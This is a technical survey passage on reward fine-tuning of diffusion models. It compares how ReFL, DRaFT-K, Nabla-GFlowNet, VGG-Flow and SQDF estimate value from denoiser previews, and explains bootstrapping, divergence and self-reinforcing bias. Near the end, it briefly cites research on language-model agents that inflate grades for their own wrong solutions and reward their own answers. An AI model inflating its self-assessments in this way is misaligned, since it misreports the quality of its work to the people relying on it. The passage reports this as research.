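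ReFL (reward feedback learning) uses the predictor path alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced it together with the preference model of that name. With a 40-step sampler, each reward update works as follows. The policy denoises from pure noise to a random point between steps 30 and 40, without recording gradients. It then makes one more network call, this time with gradients, and turns the result into a preview. The reward model scores

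r(D_θ(sg[x_t])),

where sg marks a stop-gradient, and the update changes θ to raise that score.

For a flow-matching model, where x̂_0 = x_t − t v_θ(x_t, t), the gradient is

−t (∂v_θ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇r(x̂_0).

The update therefore shifts the predicted velocity to move the preview up the reward gradient. This trains the generator as well as the predictor, because the sampler uses the same velocity to take its next step. But the preview shows where the sampler would end up if it followed this velocity all the way to t = 0. In practice, the sampler takes one short step and runs the network again, so the finished image improves only to the extent that later steps continue in the same direction.

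Xu and colleagues restricted ReFL to late steps after scoring previews generated from one prompt with several seeds. Every preview scored low until about step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally distinguished them. ReFL doesn't correct the remaining preview error, but it alternates reward updates with the ordinary pretraining loss on image-caption pairs, which slows overfitting to the reward.

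*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) proposes DRaFT-K, in which the policy runs the whole sampler and the reward function scores the finished sample x_0 instead of a preview. A stop-gradient K steps before the end keeps gradients from reaching earlier steps. Within the last K steps, gradients flow both into the weights used at each step and through the noisy samples that connect the steps.

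The score has no preview error, so the only approximation is in the gradient. Lee and colleagues describe DRaFT-K as applying guidance from the finished image at the last K steps and no guidance at the others. All steps share the same weights, so training also changes the earlier steps, but no gradient measures whether the change improves them. Setting K to the full number of steps would remove this problem, but it requires a lot of memory or recomputation, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradients could explode.

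With K = 1, the finished image is itself a one-step prediction from the least noisy state, and the algorithm is the same as ReFL restricted to the last step. Clark and colleagues preferred this setting for its balance of reward and compute, whereas Xu and colleagues had found training on the last step alone "very unstable". A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, has the policy predict the clean image again, and sums the reward gradients from several such predictions. The current policy makes these predictions, but at a noise level where little uncertainty remains.

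### Previews as regression targets: Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow

Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow instead differentiate the preview's reward with respect to the noisy sample, treat the result as an estimate of the value gradient, and train the policy to take the step implied by this gradient.

Liu and colleagues introduced Nabla-GFlowNet in their 2024 paper on gradient-informed GFlowNets. In the notation x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t ε, and after rescaling by α, its estimate of the soft value's gradient is

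G(x_t) = a_t² ∇r(D_θ(x_t)) + c_φ(x_t),

where the gradient is with respect to x_t and c_φ is a correction network with its own weights φ. The predictor is the current policy. The attenuation factor a_t² rises from almost 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished sample, so the preview counts for little where it is least reliable. At the finished sample the value is exactly the reward, and an extra loss term pushes c_φ towards zero there.

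Training starts by sampling trajectories from the policy and selecting about a tenth of their transitions, always including the last. For a transition from x_t to a less noisy x_s, the policy and the reference model each specify a Gaussian with the same variance σ² but different means. The main loss is

‖(μ_θ(x_t) − μ_ref(x_t))/σ² − G(x_s)/α‖².

The loss is zero when the policy has shifted its mean by σ²G/α, which is the optimal shift if G is the true gradient of the soft value. A companion loss applies a matching condition at x_t. Both losses also train the correction network.

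The weights θ appear twice in this loss, in the policy's step and in the preview that defines the target. Training can therefore reduce the mismatch by moving either the step or the target towards the other. Moving the target requires second-order derivatives, because the target already contains a gradient. The published equations have no stop-gradient on the preview. Liu and colleagues found that training with the second-order terms gave a worse trade-off between reward, diversity and fidelity to the original model than training without them.

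VGG-Flow (value gradient guidance), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes that route explicitly. With time running as it does here, its preview and gradient estimate are

x̂_0 = x_t − t sg[v_θ(x_t, t)],

G(x_t) = (1 − t)² sg[∇r(x̂_0)] + c_φ(x_t).

The policy then learns to match v_θ = v_ref − G/α, where α sets how strongly changes to the velocity are penalized. The sign is negative because v points towards the noise. The predictor is almost certainly the current policy, because the paper uses the same unsubscripted symbol for the preview's velocity and the velocity that generates the training trajectories, and marks the reference velocity separately.

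The outer stop-gradient makes the reward part of the target constant, so the policy can approach the target but cannot move it within an update. The inner stop-gradient applies even when the reward is differentiated with respect to x_t. It replaces the preview's true derivative, I − t ∂v_θ/∂x_t, with the identity matrix, which avoids a backward pass through the large generator. Liu and colleagues report that this also improved results.

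The inner stop-gradient drops a derivative that, for an exact denoiser, equals ((1 − t)/t²) Cov[x_0 | x_t]. This derivative is large where a small change in x_t could change the outcome and close to zero where the outcome is settled. Without it, the gradient in the two-outcome model with r = 2x is 2 at every x_t, even where no small push could keep the sample from ending at −1. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the methods lists VGG-Flow as using the full derivative, which conflicts with VGG-Flow's own formula.

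Nabla-GFlowNet uses the same factor, (1 − t)², since a_t = 1 − t in flow matching. The factor partly compensates for the missing derivative at high noise, but it reduces the signal more than the derivative would. For a reference model that produces a Gaussian with variance 1, the true derivative is (1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²), or 0.29 at t = 0.8 and 1.18 at t = 0.2. The corresponding values of (1 − t)² are 0.04 and 0.64, so the correction network would have to supply the difference.

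VGG-Flow and ReFL are derived differently, but they initially push the policy in the same direction. Before training, v_θ equals v_ref and the correction is close to zero, so the gradient of VGG-Flow's loss pushes v_θ opposite to ∇r(x̂_0), as ReFL does, but with a weight proportional to (1 − t)²/α instead of t. VGG-Flow stops pushing when v_θ reaches a target, while ReFL continues until something else, such as the pretraining loss, counteracts it.

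A stop-gradient keeps gradients from passing through the predictor, but the target can still change as the policy trains. If the policy reaches VGG-Flow's initial target, its preview at x_t shifts along the reward gradient by t(1 − t)²∇r(x̂_0)/α. The next target is then computed from the shifted preview.

### Training through the state: SQDF

SQDF (soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning), the method in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, lets gradients flow through the state path but not the predictor path. Its predictor f is a consistency model, a network trained to map any noisy sample directly to the image a deterministic sampler would reach. The weights of f stay frozen. In the experiments, f is a publicly available adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is also the reference model.

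An update starts from a noisy sample x_t in a buffer of stored trajectories. The policy takes one step, x_s = μ_θ(x_t) + σε, and f predicts the finished image from x_s. If k steps remain, counting the one just taken, the loss is

−γ^(k−1) r(f(x_s)) + α KL(p_θ(x_s | x_t) ‖ p_ref(x_s | x_t)).

Because the random step is written as a mean plus noise, the reward gradient can pass back through f to x_s and then into the weights that produced μ_θ. It stops there because x_t is stored data. The stored sample can come from an older version of the policy, since the condition for an optimal step applies at every x_t, however the sampler reached it.

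Since f never changes, the policy can raise the score only by choosing a different x_s, but it can still find noisy samples that f misjudges.

The discount γ reduces the reward's influence on early steps. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward has a weight of 0.006 at the first step and about 0.08 halfway through. The loss does not discount the KL term, so the first step behaves as if α were 175 times larger. The paper justifies the discount by arguing that early steps have little influence on the final sample and that their value estimates are the least accurate. The first argument is weaker, because the early steps settle an image's layout.

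Discounting in SQDF also differs from the attenuation in Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow because it changes the target policy. Those two methods have a correction network that could in principle restore the signal that attenuation removes, which would keep the target policy the same, but SQDF has no such network. In practice the difference may be small, because Lee and colleagues found that the existing correction networks had a negligible effect.

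The consistency model learns to reproduce the endpoints of deterministic runs, not averages, although the paper presents it as a more accurate estimate of the conditional mean. In the two-outcome model, a perfect consistency model would jump from −1 to +1 at x_t = 0, so its reward would have zero gradient on either side. A real network smooths such jumps, so the size of the gradient near a decision between two compositions may depend on how the network smooths them.

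### Which predictor fits which target

The soft value depends on the reference model's completions of x_t, so it does not change during training. A method that aims for the penalised optimum therefore has a reason to use the reference model as its predictor, or a model distilled from it, as SQDF does. The policy's own value, E_θ[r(x_0) | x_t], changes with every update. It is the right quantity for judging how a step affects the current policy's final output, which ReFL, DRaFT-K and methods such as GRPO try to improve.

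The distinction is easy to lose because the soft value also has a second expression, which SQDF's derivation uses. It equals the expected reward under the optimal policy minus the KL penalty that this policy still has to pay:

V_soft(x_t) = E_*[r(x_0) | x_t] − α E_*[remaining KL | x_t].

A current preview need not approach the soft value as training converges, because its reward leaves out the penalty. In the two-outcome model with r = 2x and α = 1, the optimal policy ends at +1 about 98% of the time and earns an average reward of 1.93. Subtracting its penalty of 0.60 gives the soft value, 1.325. At the start of sampling, the reference preview underestimates this value at 0, and the preview of a fully tuned denoiser overestimates it at 1.93.

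The gradients differ even more. The table gives them at x_t = 0, per unit of (1 − t)x_t/t², without attenuation or correction.

| Quantity | Gradient at x_t = 0 |
|---|---|
| Soft value | 0.96 |
| Reward of the reference preview | 2 |
| Reward of a fully tuned policy's preview | 0.14 |

The tuned policy ends at +1 from almost any starting point near zero, so small changes in x_t hardly affect its preview. If this policy computed a new target from its own preview, the target would be about a seventh of the push needed to keep the policy unchanged.

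A perfect correction network would correct either estimate, and Lee and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient would be unbiased. But the choice of predictor determines how hard the correction is to learn. With the reference preview, the network would always have to subtract 1.04 at this point. With a current preview, it would have to subtract 1.04 at the start of training and add 0.82 at the end, so its target would change as the policy does.

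The two previews are more informative together. Combining Tweedie's formula with the optimal policy's tilt gives

∇V_soft(x_t) = α((1 − t)/t²)(x̂_0* − x̂_0^ref),

where x̂_0* is the preview of a denoiser that has reached the target and x̂_0^ref is the reference preview. In the example, x̂_0* is 0.96 and x̂_0^ref is 0. The formula cannot train a policy by itself, because x̂_0* is unknown until training has succeeded. It does show how to read the gap between a current preview and a reference preview: if training is working, the gap reflects the guidance that the policy has already absorbed, not the guidance it still lacks.

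VGG-Flow has yet another target value, the best achievable terminal reward minus (α/2)∫‖v_θ − v_ref‖² dt over the remaining path. It samples without adding noise, so each x_t has a single endpoint under a given velocity field. The adjoint equations in the VGG-Flow paper, which carry gradients backwards along a trajectory, imply that the correct value gradient depends on two models. It is the reward gradient at the endpoint the optimal policy reaches, carried back to x_t through the derivatives of the reference velocity. Late in training, a current preview may be a good guess at that endpoint, but it does not supply the reference model's derivatives, and the inner stop-gradient discards the policy's as well.

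### What a partly fine-tuned denoiser predicts

The pretrained denoiser predicts a conditional mean because it was trained with a squared-error loss. Reward fine-tuning replaces that loss, so the fine-tuned model's prediction, x_t − t v_θ(x_t, t), is still easy to compute but may not be the average of any set of images.

A denoiser's predictions are conditional means only if they describe the same distribution of finished samples at every noise level. A single round of fine-tuning can break this agreement. In the two-outcome model with r = 2x and α = 1, moving the policy all the way to VGG-Flow's initial target, with no correction, increases every preview at noise level t by 2t(1 − t)². At t = 0.5 the increase is 0.25, and the new previews are the correct conditional means for a model whose outcomes are 1.25 and −0.75, with suitably adjusted probabilities. At t = 0.9 the increase is only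 0.018, and the previews fit a model whose outcomes are 1.018 and −0.982, so no single distribution matches the previews at both noise levels.

A conditional mean must also satisfy a condition at each noise level. Its derivative with respect to x_t is proportional to a covariance matrix, so the derivative must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. Gradient updates to a large network do not enforce either property, so a partly tuned denoiser may fail to be the conditional mean for any data distribution, even at a single value of t.

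The fine-tuned denoiser's prediction also need not match the average of what the policy will actually produce. Suppose training changes only the late steps, where ReFL applies its reward. The policy's finished images would change, but its previews at high noise would still predict the reference model's images. In real networks the steps share weights, so the early previews would change too, but not necessarily by the right amount. ReFL's pretraining loss pulls the denoiser back towards the conditional mean of the images in the pretraining dataset, not of the policy's own output.

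If training reaches the penalised optimum under a memoryless noise schedule, the policy is an exact denoiser for the tilted distribution, so its preview is again a conditional mean. VGG-Flow does not guarantee this even at its optimum, because its objective penalises changes to the velocity without requiring the result to be a denoiser for the distribution it generates.

Frozen models do not escape the problem entirely. Text-to-image systems usually apply classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's prediction with the prompt and its prediction without it. VGG-Flow applies this to both the reference model and the policy, with a weight of 5. The resulting preview is

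6x̂_0^prompt − 5x̂_0^no prompt,

which extrapolates beyond both means and need not be the average of any images. Freezing the reference model keeps this error from changing, but does not make it small.

### Frozen, current and lagged predictors

The main advantage of a frozen predictor is that training cannot change its prediction for a given noisy sample, so if the score rises, the policy must have reached a different sample. A developer can also measure the predictor's error on a set of noisy samples once, and the result will still hold for those samples later.

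The disadvantage of a frozen predictor depends on which value it is used to estimate. If the target is the policy's own value, the predictor becomes outdated as the policy changes. Suppose the policy learns to repair malformed hands in its last few steps. The frozen predictor would still show malformed hands, so it would undervalue intermediate images that the policy can now repair. The soft value doesn't have this problem, because it is defined by the reference model's completions. The predictor can still become less accurate, as with guidance, when the policy reaches noisy samples unlike those the predictor was trained on.

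A current predictor reflects what the policy has learned, including any new ability to repair images. But its score can rise because the policy reached a better noisy sample or because it now predicts a better image from the same one, and the score alone does not show which. A simple check would be to store some noisy samples early in training and have successive versions of the policy predict the final images from them. Since the samples would be the same each time, any change in score would come from the predictor. Completing the same samples with the policy would show whether the finished images had improved as much as the predictions.

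Predicting with the reference model sometimes takes no more compute than predicting with the current policy. VGG-Flow already computes v_ref(x_t, t) for its matching loss, so a reference preview, x_t − t v_ref(x_t, t), would need no additional network call. In SQDF, by contrast, the predictor is an extra adapter, which takes up memory and has to exist for the chosen reference model.

A lagged copy is a compromise. The developer keeps a second set of weights θ̄, uses it to make the previews, and after each update moves it a small fraction τ of the way towards the policy:

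θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ.

With τ = 0.01, the copy takes about 69 updates to absorb half of a sudden change in the policy. The value estimate barely changes from one update to the next but still follows the policy over hundreds of updates. Many current methods fine-tune only a small set of added weights, so the copy would take up little memory. None of the five methods uses such a copy as its predictor. Nabla-GFlowNet keeps the weights from the previous update, but only to penalise abrupt changes in the network's output.

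Using a lagged copy of the policy as the predictor makes the predictions steadier but not more accurate. If the policy stops changing, the copy catches up with it, so any error that could persist with a current predictor could also persist with a lagged one. The copy is also a partly fine-tuned denoiser, so there is no more reason to treat its output as a conditional mean than the policy's. Lagging therefore makes most sense when the target is the policy's own value, because a frozen predictor would be out of date and a current one may change too quickly. When the target is the soft value, the reference model is already a fixed predictor that matches the definition.

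In the table, "target" means the value gradient that the policy's step learns to match.

| Method | Estimate | Predictor | Path of the reward gradient | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | r(x̂_0), late steps only | Current policy | Into the predictor's weights, with x_t constant | None |
| DRaFT-K | r(x_0) | None: the policy finishes the image | Through the weights and states of the last K steps | None |
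| Nabla-GFlowNet | a_t²∇r(x̂_0) + c_φ | Current policy | Into the target, and into the predictor's weights if second-order terms are kept | Correction network |
| VGG-Flow | (1 − t)²∇r(x̂_0) + c_φ | Current policy, under stop-gradient | Into the target only | Correction network |
| SQDF | γ^(k−1) r(f(x_s)) | Frozen consistency model | Through f to x_s, then into the weights of one policy step | None, but a discount on early steps |

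## Bootstrapping: estimates trained on other estimates

Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow add the output of a correction network to the gradient of the preview's reward. A developer can train this network on the rewards of finished samples, or bootstrap by training it on its own estimates at less noisy steps. Bootstrapping reduces the variance of the training targets, but it also copies errors from one step to another, and under some conditions the estimates grow without limit.

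### Two kinds of training target

Let V be a network with weights w that estimates the value of a noisy sample. One way to train it is to let the policy finish x_t, score the result, and move the estimate towards that score:

w ← w + η [r(x_0) − V(x_t)] ∇V(x_t),

where η is the learning rate and the gradient is with respect to w. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* needs only one denoising step, from x_t to x_s, and uses the estimate there as the target:

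w ← w + η [V(x_s) − V(x_t)] ∇V(x_t).

At the last step, the terminal reward replaces V(x_s). In problems that also have rewards at earlier steps, the target is the immediate reward plus γV(next state), where the discount γ, a number up to 1, determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose a half-finished image has a value of 0.5 and will end with a reward of 0 or 1. The observed outcome then has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the next denoising step moves the value to either 0.45 or 0.55, an accurate TD target has a standard deviation of 0.05. Matching that by averaging observed outcomes would take 100 completions. But unlike training on observed outcomes, TD learning copies errors in V. If V is 0.1 too high at x_s, TD learning trains the estimate at x_t to be 0.1 too high as well, and then passes the error on to still noisier samples.

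An *n-step* target is a compromise that uses V's estimate after the policy has taken n steps. A variant called TD(λ) averages the targets for every n, with weights proportional to λ^(n−1). λ = 0 gives the one-step TD target, and λ = 1 gives the observed outcome.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied the case where V is a weighted sum of fixed features and the training data come from following the policy whose value V estimates. They proved that TD(λ) then converges, and that its final error is at most

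(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. Both errors weight each state by how often the policy visits it. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 1 for λ = 1, about 11 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0. These are upper limits, and a shorter conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, notes that in many experiments training was faster with λ below 1.

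### A two-state example

The guarantee fails if the training data come from somewhere else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with only two states and one weight, w. State A leads to state B, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The estimates are V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w, which are exactly right when w = 0.

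Now train only on the transition from A to B. The target is 2γw, the current estimate is w, and the gradient of V(A) is 1, so each update gives

w ← [1 + η(2γ − 1)] w.

For any γ above 1/2, w moves away from zero. Lecture slides by Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, use w = 10, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1. The target for A is 19.8, so the first update raises w to 10.98. This also raises V(B), which raises the target to 21.74, so the gap between estimate and target grows from 9.8 to 10.76. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 50 updates w is about 1,072.

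Suppose B leads to an end state whose value is known to be 0. Training on that transition gives w ← (1 − 4η)w, because the error is −2w and the gradient of V(B) is 2. Applying both updates together multiplies w by 0.698, so repeating this quickly brings w close to zero. On average, w shrinks as long as the final transition makes up at least about a fifth of the updates.

If B led back to itself instead of to the known end, w would grow even if both states were updated equally often. B's update would change w by only −4η(1 − γ)w, or −0.004w, while A's would change it by +0.098w.

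### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. Function approximation means that states share weights, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Data are off-policy if states appear in them more or less often than the policy being evaluated would visit those states.

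Removing any one of the three stops the growth in the example:

- Without bootstrapping, the target for A is the observed outcome, 0, and w shrinks by a factor of 1 − η at each update.
- Without function approximation, A and B have separate estimates. The estimate for A settles at γ times the estimate for B, which stays wrong because no update ever corrects it.
- With on-policy data, every run that passes from A to B also continues from B to the end, so the correcting update is as common as the harmful one.

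Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explain why the sampling frequencies matter. Replacing every estimate with its bootstrapped target brings the estimates closer to the true values, if the error weights states by how often the policy visits them. Fitting the model to those targets can't undo this progress if the fit weights states the same way, but it can if the fit weights them differently. In the example, fitting A alone would change w to 1.98w. They also show that for any sampling frequencies other than the policy's own visit frequencies, one-step TD learning diverges on some process with some set of features.

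Divergence does not require a large neural network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with Baird's counterexample, another small problem in which a linear estimate diverges. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear estimate that diverges even on on-policy data, but they described it as contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave the same way.

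### How often deep networks diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for divergence in variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games by bootstrapping from stored, partly off-policy experience. They trained each of 336 configurations three times on each of 57 games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. They counted a run as *soft-diverging* if any estimate exceeded that limit.

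No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with standard Q-learning, which uses the highest estimated value among the next actions as its target. The rate was 94% with one-step targets and 21% with ten-step targets. Sampling the stored experience more unevenly, which makes it more off-policy, raised the rate for standard Q-learning from 52% to 77%. Estimates often rose above a million and then returned to plausible values.

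Runs with impossible value estimates usually played worse. Some played reasonably well even with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

More recent experiments show that the risk depends heavily on the set-up. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) stressed soft actor-critic, a method for controlling simulated robots, by using very wide critics without normalisation and updating them four times per environment step. They stopped a run when its critic's loss or value estimates exploded. Within 80,000 steps, this happened in 31 of 64 runs on a walking task and 11 of 32 on a task with a four-legged robot, but in none of 40 runs on three other tasks.

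In a separate comparison on the walking task, 17 of 32 ordinary critics exploded, but none of the 32 with layer normalisation did. Layer normalisation rescales the activations inside the network. The normalised critics ended with a lower median return, however. How fast the estimates had grown by step 15,000 also partly predicted which runs would explode first, although the estimates at that point were typically more than 100 times smaller than when the runs exploded.

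### What target networks do

DQN's main defence against runaway estimates is a *target network*, a copy of the value network that supplies the bootstrapped targets and stays fixed between occasional updates. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that without it, raising the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next state too, and therefore the target.

In the Atari experiments, two of the methods correct for the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, but only one uses the target network to evaluate the chosen action. That method soft-diverged in about 10% of runs, compared with 33% for the other.

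A target network slows the growth of w in the two-state example, but w still grows without limit. If the developer copies w into the target network every 50 updates and η = 0.1, w moves almost all the way to 1.98 times the copied weight before the next copy. It therefore roughly doubles every 50 updates, compared with growing 107-fold without a target network.

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved that several linear methods converge if they combine a modified target network with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the two-state example, adding a penalty of κw²/2 to half the squared error would change the fitted weight from 1.98 times the copied weight to 1.98/(1 + κ) times. To stop the growth, κ would have to be at least 0.98, so the penalty would count almost as much as the squared error. The penalty also pulls the weights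 towards zero, which is the correct value in this example, but this pull usually introduces an error.

Updating the copy less often can also slow learning. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) compared intervals in a small problem with a separate estimate for every state and action. Learning sometimes failed completely with short intervals, was fast but then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

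### Where diffusion fine-tuning bootstraps

Scoring a preview is truncated lookahead, because it replaces the remaining steps with a shortcut. It isn't bootstrapping, because it doesn't train one value estimate towards another. With a frozen predictor, a bad preview at t = 0.7 doesn't affect the preview made from a given sample at t = 0.8. ReFL and SQDF therefore don't bootstrap, however large their preview errors are.

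Bootstrapping enters when a method trains a correction network by requiring estimates at neighbouring steps to agree. VGG-Flow does this with the value gradient G, which is the preview's gradient plus the correction. For a short step from x_t to x_s, the condition is approximately

G(x_t) = G(x_s) − (t − s)(∇v_ref)ᵀ G(x_s),

where the step follows the velocity v_ref − G/α. The equation carries the later gradient back to x_t, allowing for how the reference model would turn a small change in x_t into a change in x_s. Liu and colleagues train on the squared mismatch in the continuous-time version of this condition. A separate boundary loss trains G(x_0) to equal ∇r(x_0), which is the only point where the method compares the correction with the real reward.

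Nabla-GFlowNet passes information backwards through the policy. Liu and colleagues differentiate the condition for an optimal step with respect to each of its endpoints. One derivative links the policy's step to the correction G(x_s), and the other links the correction G(x_t) to that step. An error in G(x_s) can therefore distort the step, which then distorts G(x_t).

VGG-Flow's published consistency loss differs from TD learning because it has no stop-gradient on the correction at either end of the step. In the two-state example, minimising half the squared mismatch in this way would give

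w ← [1 − η(2γ − 1)²] w,

which shrinks w. The loss therefore avoids this particular form of divergence. But training can now reduce a mismatch by making the accurate later estimate agree with the inaccurate earlier one, and only the boundary loss prevents the estimates from agreeing on the wrong answer.

### Training the correction on observed outcomes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Score as Action*, combine a preview with a correction without bootstrapping. Their value network is

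V(x_t) = cos(πt/2) r(x̂_0) + sin(πt/2) F(x_t),

where F is the learned correction. At t = 0 the correction has no weight, so the estimate for a finished image is exactly its terminal reward. VGG-Flow and Nabla-GFlowNet only encourage this with a loss.

Zhao and colleagues run the policy to the end and train F so that V predicts the observed outcome, which here includes the drift penalty for the rest of the path. They considered a temporal-difference (TD) version, but in continuous time it would involve second derivatives of V, which they expected to be hard to optimise.

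They compared five designs for the value network on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward.

| Input to the reward model | Input to the correction | Weight of the correction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sample | Noisy sample | 1 − cos(πt/2) | 2.63 |
| Noisy sample | Preview | 1 − cos(πt/2) | 2.51 |
| Preview | Noisy sample | 1 − cos(πt/2) | 0.67 |
| Preview | Preview | 1 − cos(πt/2) | 0.66 |
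| Preview | Noisy sample | sin(πt/2) | 0.29 |

The error fell from 2.51 to 0.29 after three changes were made together: to the reward model's input, the correction's input and the weighting. Scoring the preview instead of the noisy sample, with nothing else changed, cut the error from 2.63 to 0.67. Giving the correction more weight at intermediate noise levels then cut it to 0.29.

These figures measure how well the value network fits outcomes, not how good the fine-tuned images are. They also include the randomness of the outcomes, so even a perfect value network might not reach zero. The comparison supports starting from a preview, but the alternative was weak because it gave noisy samples to a reward model designed for finished images. The figures also don't compare outcome training with bootstrapping.

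Other methods also learn from outcomes. The stitched critic in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* learns the ordinary value by predicting the clean image's reward. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) describes estimating the soft value by training a network to predict exp(r(x_0)/α), then taking α times the logarithm of its output. These targets can differ by orders of magnitude. With α = 0.1, a reward of 0 gives a target of 1 and a reward of 1 gives about 22,000, so a few good outcomes can dominate the fit.

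A developer can also learn the value first, then use it in place of the final reward. *Value-as-Return* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) does this for short segments of the denoising path. This gives the policy n-step targets that are less noisy than full outcomes but include any error in the value estimate at the end of the segment.

### Why fine-tuning can be an easier case

Because generation always ends after a known number of steps, a simple and safe kind of bootstrapping is possible. A developer could use a separate value network for each noise level, train the last step's network on exact terminal rewards, freeze it, use it to train the network for the step before, and so on back to the first step. Every network would have fixed targets, so no update could change its own target.

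Errors would still travel backwards, but they could only add up. If each network's estimate were 0.01 higher than the average of its targets, the estimate at the start of a 50-step path would be 0.5 too high. That could be a serious error, but unlike w in the two-state example, it couldn't grow with further training.

The transitions are also known, so a developer can sample as many next steps as needed from any noisy sample. By contrast, an agent that bootstraps from states simulated by a learned model of its environment may learn from transitions that could never happen. The developer can also evaluate the terminal reward for any finished sample.

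*Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?* (Mou, 2025) uses these properties to show that diffusion fine-tuning can be reduced to a series of regressions. The method estimates f = exp(V_soft/α) instead of the soft value V_soft. This makes the equation linear, whereas the equation for V_soft contains the square of its gradient. Under the reference model, f(x_t) is the average of f(x_s) over the possible next steps.

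The linear equation also changes what counts as off-policy. Samples from the reference model are off-policy for evaluating the optimal policy, but they are on-policy for learning f, because f averages over the reference model's completions. Mou's proof depends on this match between the data and the equation, much as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's does.

The algorithm starts with a guess at f and repeatedly solves a least-squares problem whose targets depend on the previous guess. It still bootstraps, but the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a limit. That limit is a constant times the error of the best available function, plus a term that falls as the amount of data grows.

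The error includes both the value of f and its gradient. Mou points out that predicting exp(r(x_0)/α) directly gives no such assurance, and that its targets are very noisy when x_t is far from the finished sample.

The constant can be large. For rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, part of it grows in proportion to 1/α when α is small, so the guarantee weakens as the drift penalty weakens. The guarantee also requires every denoising step to add noise, so it does not cover VGG-Flow's deterministic sampler.

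### What shared weights change

Practical methods use a single network for all noise levels, and some use the policy itself to make the preview. The table shows how these choices affect the conditions for Mou's result.

| Condition | Effect of shared network weights |
|---|---|
| Known transitions | None, if the reference model stays frozen |
| Exact terminal reward | None on the reward, but the network's estimate at t = 0 can drift unless the design fixes it |
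| Training samples from the reference model | None, but VGG-Flow and Nabla-GFlowNet use samples from the policy |
| Convex set of candidate functions | Broken by an ordinary neural network |
| Same candidate functions throughout training | Broken if the policy makes the preview |

Sharing weights across noise levels removes the protection of training one level at a time. The two-state example with a known end has only two steps and an exact terminal value, but w still grows if the final transition is too rare in the data. With separate weights, B's estimate would move to zero and A's would follow, however rare that transition was.

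Mou's guarantee can still hold when levels share weights. The theorem covers a single function of both x_t and t if the set of candidate functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex set, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size can reproduce. Mou leaves neural networks to future work.

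The choice of training steps matters more when noise levels share weights. Training on every step of complete reference trajectories keeps the data on-policy for f. Training mostly on high-noise steps would make the data off-policy and tie fewer updates to the terminal reward. Nabla-GFlowNet always includes the last transition when it selects steps, which gives the real reward more influence than random selection would.

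Sharing weights between the policy and the value estimate is a larger departure from Mou's method, which keeps the set of candidate functions fixed while it learns f and derives the policy from f afterwards. When the preview comes from the current policy, the set changes at every policy update. Training the correction on observed outcomes avoids bootstrapping, but the set still depends on the policy because Zhao and colleagues' preview also comes from the policy. Using the reference model for the preview would remove this dependence.

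## When errors in the estimate reinforce themselves

A value estimate has a *self-reinforcing bias* if its error changes the policy in a way that makes the error larger. This can happen because of bootstrapping, because the current policy makes the preview, or because the policy determines its own training data.

In a simple model of the loop, the estimate starts with an error b, and each unit of error in one round of training adds g units to the original error in the next. The error is then b, b + gb, b + gb + g²b, and so on. If g, the *loop gain*, is between −1 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the original error, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the error grows without limit. A negative gain makes successive errors partly cancel, so a gain of −0.5 leaves two-thirds of the original error. At −1 or below, the error swings back and forth without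 settling.

A *fixed bias* has a gain of zero, so training doesn't make it worse, though it can still do serious damage. For Gaussian outputs with λσ = 1, the reference preview's push is three times too strong at pure noise, both before training and after a thousand updates.

Selecting for lucky errors once doesn't create a loop either. If a developer scores ten images with a noisy reward and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high. Scoring the image again removes the excess on average, and the choice doesn't affect how the next ten images are scored. The excess can reinforce itself only if training uses the inflated score as a target.

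*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model agents that grade their own solutions and reuse them later. Inflated grades for wrong solutions may just be miscalibration, but they create a feedback loop if the agent also relies most on the wrong solutions with the most inflated grades. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a related loop in models that reward their own answers.

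### Maximisation bias and double estimators

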